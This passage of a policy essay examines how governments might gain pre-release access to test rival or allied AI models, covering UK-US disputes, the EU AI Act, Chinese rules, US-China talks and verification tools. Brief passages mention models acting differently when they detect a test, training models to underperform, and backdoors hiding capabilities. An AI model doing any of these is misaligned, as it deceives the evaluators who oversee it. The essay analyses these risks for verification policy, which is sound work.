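The US government has a reasonable case for testing first, because a model that finds flaws in American networks gives it a chance to repair them. But if the release date is fixed, each day of US review leaves the ally one less day to test. If a company has a model ready four weeks before launch and the US review takes three, the British testers have one week, about what they had for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

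On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Most of the public evidence for the reversal comes from British sources.

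The University of Surrey researchers recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. The 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes mentioned sharing access, but it was a memorandum of understanding, which is not normally legally binding. A stronger guarantee would have to specify how soon the ally gets a model, which version it gets, and on what grounds the host government may refuse.

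### What European law allows

The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose AI models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act. It may evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the law, if the company's documents leave this unclear, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It may appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

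The article's wording could cover anything from black-box to white-box access. It does not mention weights, activations or fine-tuning, so the Commission could argue that "technical means" includes them, and a company could dispute that. Source code alone would be a poor substitute for them.

The Act covers American and Chinese companies that put models on the EU market. This gives the Commission leverage over companies that want European customers, but it may have no power over a model that a company keeps for its own use or offers only in the United States. An American company could also face conflicting requirements if the Commission demanded access while the US government required the company to get a licence before granting it.

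Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has since used Article 92 on an American or Chinese model.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. They suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in ability might require white-box access.

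The Code has already influenced the testing of American models. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes outside testing as part of the framework it uses to comply with the Code and with a California law. But a company can satisfy the Code by hiring private evaluators, so it does not guarantee governments access.

### What China requires

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever built the model. Its Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion. During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors any technical support they need. Most of this is outside-the-box information, and the Measures do not expressly require a company to hand over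 its weights.

The tests mainly check whether a model's answers are acceptable. Under a technical document from February 2024, providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and have people check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. The listed risks included political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking, because the tests don't measure the most it can do.

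Under the same document, companies that built services on someone else's model were to use one already filed with the authorities. This made it hard to build a public service in China on an unfiled foreign model. The authorities can also have non-compliant overseas services blocked.

These rules, like the EU's, apply only to companies that want to enter the market, so Anthropic, which stays out of it, does not need to submit a model.

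### Joint exercises and published weights

Several countries' AI institutes belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise published in July 2025, members worked on methods for testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice. AISI's summaries of both events describe shared methods but do not mention any right to test a member's unreleased models.

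Shared testing methods are still useful. If the two institutes that tested o1 had agreed on the hacking tasks beforehand, they could have compared their results directly.

Foreign evaluators have had their deepest access to models whose developers publish the weights. AISI tested two of these, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they hacked about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly tested China's Kimi K3, shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights.

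Evaluators don't need the Chinese government's permission to study a Chinese model whose weights are published. AISI can therefore examine a model from a rival state more closely than it can examine Claude or GPT through queries, though the developer may be keeping a stronger model private.

### How access has varied

| Foreign evaluator | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, working with the US one | o1 | Queries before release, for a "limited period" |
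| UK institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week before release |
| UK institute | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | Pre-release snapshots |
| UK institute | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release |
| Singapore's institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Queries inside a secure enclave, with the questions hidden from Google |
| Norway's Centre for AI Security and Safety | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Published documents only |
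| Any state | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | A full copy, with no time limit |

In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian centre examined how open and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was and did not set out to test the models. Any government can do this kind of review without permission, but it has to rely on the tests the company chose to run and publish.

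Foreign governments have mostly had black-box access to closed models. The better black-box access included early snapshots or fewer safeguards. Tests whose length is known usually lasted days or weeks.

Until mid-2026, a British evaluator mainly needed the company's consent. After that, it also needed the US government not to object. Twice within four months, Washington restricted foreign access or asked companies to withhold it. Both restrictions were short, and Britain could lobby the US, a close ally, to end the second. A rival state would have much less influence over the host country, so it would need its access written into an agreement before testing began.

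## What would rivals with unequal AI programs concede?

The United States and China have not announced any agreement to let each other's evaluators test an AI model, at any level of access. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. A deal on testing would be harder to reach, partly because one country's AI program is ahead of the other's, so the same terms would require one side to give up more than the other.

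### Where the talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025).

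On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that the latest round of trade talks was the first to include a dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

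Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

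On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Through such an exchange, a Chinese evaluator could learn how American testers measure hacking ability but would still have no right to test an unreleased American model. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's public summary did not list testing as a topic. Neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident.

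Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions evaluators or access to models. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

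The September statements also promised another exchange on AI in November. It is unclear whether the exchange took place separately from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What each side risks

The country with the stronger models has more secrets to lose. Its models' answers are more useful for distillation, and its training methods and scaffolding would help a rival more than the rival's would help it. But it could also learn about the rival's AI program. Former US officials told Chow that even talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, and testing Chinese models directly could reveal more.

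The follower risks exposing its weakness. The leader has a reason to be cautious while it is unsure whether the follower has a strong model in reserve. Test results could reduce that uncertainty, and might also help the leader judge whether its chip restrictions are working. Yet a poor score might not reassure the leader, because failed tests do not establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The follower could be embarrassed by a low score and still be suspected of hiding something better.

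The leader's interest in a deal also depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Daley considers an agreement in which each side warns the other of large training runs. Two states might want this if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear being surprised. If the leader thinks it could gain a lasting and decisive advantage, it has little reason to help its rival see that advantage coming.

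### A worked example

Suppose each government assigns points to what it would gain from testing the rival's model and what it would lose by letting the rival test its own. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Access | Leader's gain if it receives this | Leader's loss if it grants this | Follower's gain if it receives this | Follower's loss if it grants this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
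| De facto white-box | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| White-box | 6 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

The leader's loss rises steeply at the last level of access because the follower would then have a copy of a better model than its own. Each government accepts a deal only if it is better than no deal, which is worth zero.

| Deal | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both grant black-box access | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Both grant de facto white-box access | 5 − 8 = −3 | 9 − 3 = +6 |
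| Both grant white-box access | 6 − 20 = −14 | 15 − 8 = +7 |
| Leader grants black-box, follower grants de facto white-box | 5 − 3 = +2 | 4 − 3 = +1 |

The leader rejects every equal deal, even the shallowest. Of the six possible unequal deals, only the one in the last row is acceptable to both sides.

The follower could make two of the equal deals acceptable to the leader by offering something else as well. If both sides grant black-box access, the follower gains three points and the leader loses one. If the follower also gave the leader something worth two points, each would end up one point ahead. China could offer a more reliable supply of rare earths, for example. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House raised that supply at the September summit. No such offer could make an exchange of full copies acceptable to both sides, because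 the leader loses twice as much as the follower gains.

The unequal deal may also be hard for the follower's government to defend at home. If accepting a lower status reduced its payoff by two points, it would be one point worse off than with no deal. The leader could give up 1.5 points of its two-point gain to compensate the follower, perhaps by licensing more chips, and both sides would then be half a point better off than with no deal. But chips were not part of the September proposal.

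Staged access is another solution. Suppose the follower loses no status by accepting unequal access at first, as long as the agreement sets a date for equal access. Until then, the two states build a secure interface and try to break it. If this reduces the leader's loss from granting de facto white-box access from eight points to four, equal access at that level leaves the leader one point better off and the follower six.

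The leader would still prefer to stay at the unequal stage, where it is two points ahead, so it has a reason to delay. But if it broke its promise, the follower would again lose status and would do better to leave. The leader is therefore choosing between one point and none, so it should keep the promise.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the leader expected its advantage to last and valued its secrets more highly, it might lose six points instead of three by granting black-box access, and would then reject the unequal deal too. It would also reject the later stage if the secure interface reduced its loss only to six.

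### What published weights have already conceded

Chinese companies that publish their weights have already given foreign evaluators full access to those models, regardless of relations between the governments. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that shortly before a conference in early November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model through its cloud service.

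This openness may weaken China's bargaining position. In the example, the leader gains five points from de facto white-box access to the follower's models. Suppose American evaluators already get four of those points from models anyone can download. An agreement covering the unpublished models would then add only one point, so the leader would refuse to give up three points for it. The follower would also lose less by granting access, because the leader already knows a lot about its models, but that would not change the leader's decision.

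The division could also be the other way round, since a government worried about a secret military model would be much more interested in the models companies keep back than in those they release. If downloadable models provided only one of the five points, the unequal deal would still leave the leader one point ahead.

China could also promise that its companies will keep publishing their models' weights. That would matter only if the United States wanted them to continue and thought they might otherwise stop. It might not want this, because criminals can download the weights too. The companies also published the weights for their own reasons, so Beijing may not have thought of publication as something to trade.

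### Equal access and equal information

Two states can grant each other the same access and learn very different amounts. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allows members to make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues describe it, the aircraft may carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. These rules give every member the same access, but a member with good spy satellites learns less from a flight than one without them.

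The same is true of models. If the United States and China each allowed the other 200,000 queries, the more experienced evaluators would probably elicit more from the model they tested, and developers in the country that is behind would probably gain more from training on the answers. American evaluators can also study the published Chinese models in detail and use what they learn to test the private ones, while Chinese evaluators cannot do this with American models whose weights have never been public.

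Reciprocity of information would mean that each side can answer the same question about the other's model with the same confidence. Suppose the question is whether a model's hacking ability is below a red line. A weak model may fail even much easier tasks, so an evaluator with limited access can be fairly confident that it is below the line. A strong model is closer to the line, so the evaluator would need fine-tuning, a large inference budget and more time to reach the same confidence.

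Giving both sides equal information would therefore often require deeper access to the leader's model, but the only workable unequal deal in the example requires deeper access to the follower's. No choice of access level removes this conflict. Negotiators could reduce it by making deep access less harmful to the leader, or by asking a question that can be answered with shallow access. I expect them to begin with the same access on both sides, because it is easier to write into an agreement and to defend at home, even if one side learns more from it.

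### The 1963 test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Daley recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven. Inspections could reassure the country that made them, but they also gave it an opportunity to spy.

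Neither number would have given certainty. If inspectors chose at random among 100 unexplained tremors a year (an invented figure), three inspections would have a 3% chance of covering any particular tremor, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Daley saw both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

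An AI agreement could likewise cover the easy subjects, such as incidents, testing methods and models already on sale, and leave out the unpublished models that each side most wants to know about. This prediction rests on an analogy, which is limited because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, while a model can gain a dangerous ability without producing any signal that outsiders can detect.

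Opponents of the test ban also used a real technical problem. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of being caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could point to hidden passwords and undetectable backdoors in the same way. The proofs are sound, but it is uncertain whether a state could use such methods to hide a complex skill, and opponents could treat the bare possibility as decisive.

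Technical work can make some of these disputes easier to settle. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley recommends similar work for AI, in much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national exercises.

### Should rivals start with shallow access?

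Some researchers think only modest cooperation is realistic for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told EconoTimes that the two countries might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even this.

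A leading country has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues attribute this to the obvious shared benefit and to the early devices being simple enough to explain without revealing much about American weapons. Basic methods for testing AI models might meet both conditions.

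Shallow access would be enough for an agreement that needs only a lower bound on a model's capability, such as a promise to warn each other when a model can break into networks without help. Daley points out that both sides would give up less under such an agreement than under a cap on capability, because each can continue development.

This approach might never lead to deeper access, and black-box access cannot show that a rival's model is below a cap, however many years the arrangement lasts. In the worked example, even an equal exchange of queries leaves the leader worse off. Starting with models already on public sale would avoid most of that loss, since the rival can often access them anyway, but the evaluators would learn less.

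### Could privacy tools make deep access acceptable?

A more ambitious proposal is for states to build tools that let an evaluator examine a model in depth while revealing only the agreed result. The essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by amodo, argues that such tools would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

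In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University reaches a related conclusion by criticizing American self-testing. Dong objects that mostly American institutions set the standards for judging American companies' products. When a company declares a model safe to release, outsiders often cannot tell whether it assessed the model alone or with an independent body. Dong also argues that companies' decisions about who gets access to their best models follow geopolitical alliances more than safety records.

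The dispute over Britain's access to American models somewhat supports this last point, though it also shows that even an ally can lose access. The criticism of self-testing is weaker where government institutes have run their own tests, as Britain's has. China's safety assessments are no more open to foreign evaluators. Dong does acknowledge that, for Washington, a safety pledge offers little reassurance without outside verification.

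Dong proposes building verification before trust, as the Cold War powers did with satellites, seismographs and inspections. Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would decide together which abilities to test and how to test them without exposing weights or trade secrets. Testing would have to be continuous, because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

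Dong notes that cryptography can already prove some facts about a computation without revealing the weights. Privacy tools can make fine-tuning and other deep tests less dangerous to the host, but even with them, a test that fails to elicit a capability doesn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

The tools may also leak more than their designers intend. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, electricity data and job advertisements. Even a year of monthly pass-or-fail results would show how fast the host's models were improving. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them later with better AI.

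Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the agreed finding from everything else and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it unproven that this can work against a hostile state. Without filterability, the two sides can get stuck in a loop in which the host restricts access for fear of spying, the restrictions leave the evaluator in doubt, and the evaluator's government demands more access.

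Building the tools together would help both sides trust them, but it would also give each side a chance to plant a backdoor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

### Could inspectors replace technical access?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the US-based Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that states need not wait for any of these tools. They propose "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies.

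The inspectors would be able to:

- enter offices and data centers and examine the hardware;
- question employees about their work;
- read internal messages, work logs and code, without being able to change them;
- see records of what the company's chips are doing;
- use AI agents to search all this material for possible violations.

Much of the monitoring already exists, because companies log their experiments and many record what employees do on their computers. To find secret projects elsewhere, the two governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centers, and check satellite images and electricity use.

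Choussat and Khoja designed the plan to verify a slowdown in AI development whose rules include a ban on AI systems doing research without human direction. The plan would give a foreign evaluator outside-the-box information that no amount of access to a single model can provide, though it would not directly measure what a model can do. Inspectors might discover that the company has a stronger model than the one it submitted. They could read the company's own best test results and see the scaffolding used to get them. They might also find traces of a training run meant to make a model underperform, though a short run among thousands would be easy to miss.

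Even after an inspection, an evaluator would be uncertain about the most a model can do, because the company's own staff may not know. Inspection works best as an addition to testing.

Choussat and Khoja answer the objection that inspectors would learn nearly everything by arguing that states can already steal most of it. Employees change jobs and talk, governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and AI companies are vulnerable to cyberattack. In the worked example, if the leader would lose 12 points in secrets through inspection but would lose 8 of them to ordinary spying anyway, inspection adds a loss of only 4.

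That reasoning is sound but incomplete, and the size of the extra loss is a guess. Inspectors would have permission to read organized records for years, whereas spies get fragments and may be caught. The leader would also give up more by letting inspectors in as its security improved. Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads reveals little about how to build them, while an AI company's code and messages contain much of what a rival would need to copy its methods.

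### Should dangerous tests stay secret?

Sharing capability tests carries its own risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compare four areas where rivals might cooperate: verification methods, shared protocols, research infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

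Evaluations raise several of these concerns. A good elicitation method makes a model perform better, so a rival could use it to improve its own systems. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a prompting technique that raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their models' standing instructions. A precise test of a dangerous ability could also help a developer who wanted to create it. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may contain secrets. Joint testing may also require each side to open its systems to the other.

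Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They add that this does not mean rivals should avoid the harder areas, and suggest working together on less sensitive subjects, such as whether models produce false or biased content, and on making tests more reliable. They do not propose that governments never share dangerous-capability tests with rivals, although a government could use the same concerns to argue for that stricter rule.

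The stricter rule would protect weapons knowledge, but it would leave out the abilities that a foreign evaluator most needs to measure. A bias test, for example, provides almost no evidence of whether a model can hack into a power company. Two states could instead run their dangerous tests in a place that hides the questions from the host. The host would then have to accept results from a test it had never seen, and it might suspect that the tasks were unfair or that the evaluator was using the test to look for something else.

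### What could come first

Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on these problems, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. The paper examines how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The researchers write that the available methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

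Turning goals into claims would also help with testing. A treaty could limit how many of 100 agreed tasks a model may solve with set tools and a set budget, and an evaluator can check that limit. This would be a much narrower commitment than a promise that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, so the two governments would have to decide whether it was enough.

American and Chinese evaluators could sensibly start by testing the same published model separately and comparing their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and they could use tasks and software that are already public. If one team scored 30% and the other 60%, they could find out whether the difference came from the prompts, the scaffolding or the budget.

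Such an exercise would fit the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described, and it seems more likely in the next year than access to either side's unpublished models. Early access to American models is especially unlikely given Trump's reluctance to add guardrails, reported by The Straits Times. A serious AI incident could quickly make access more likely if both governments came to fear what they don't know about each other's models more than what an inspector might learn.
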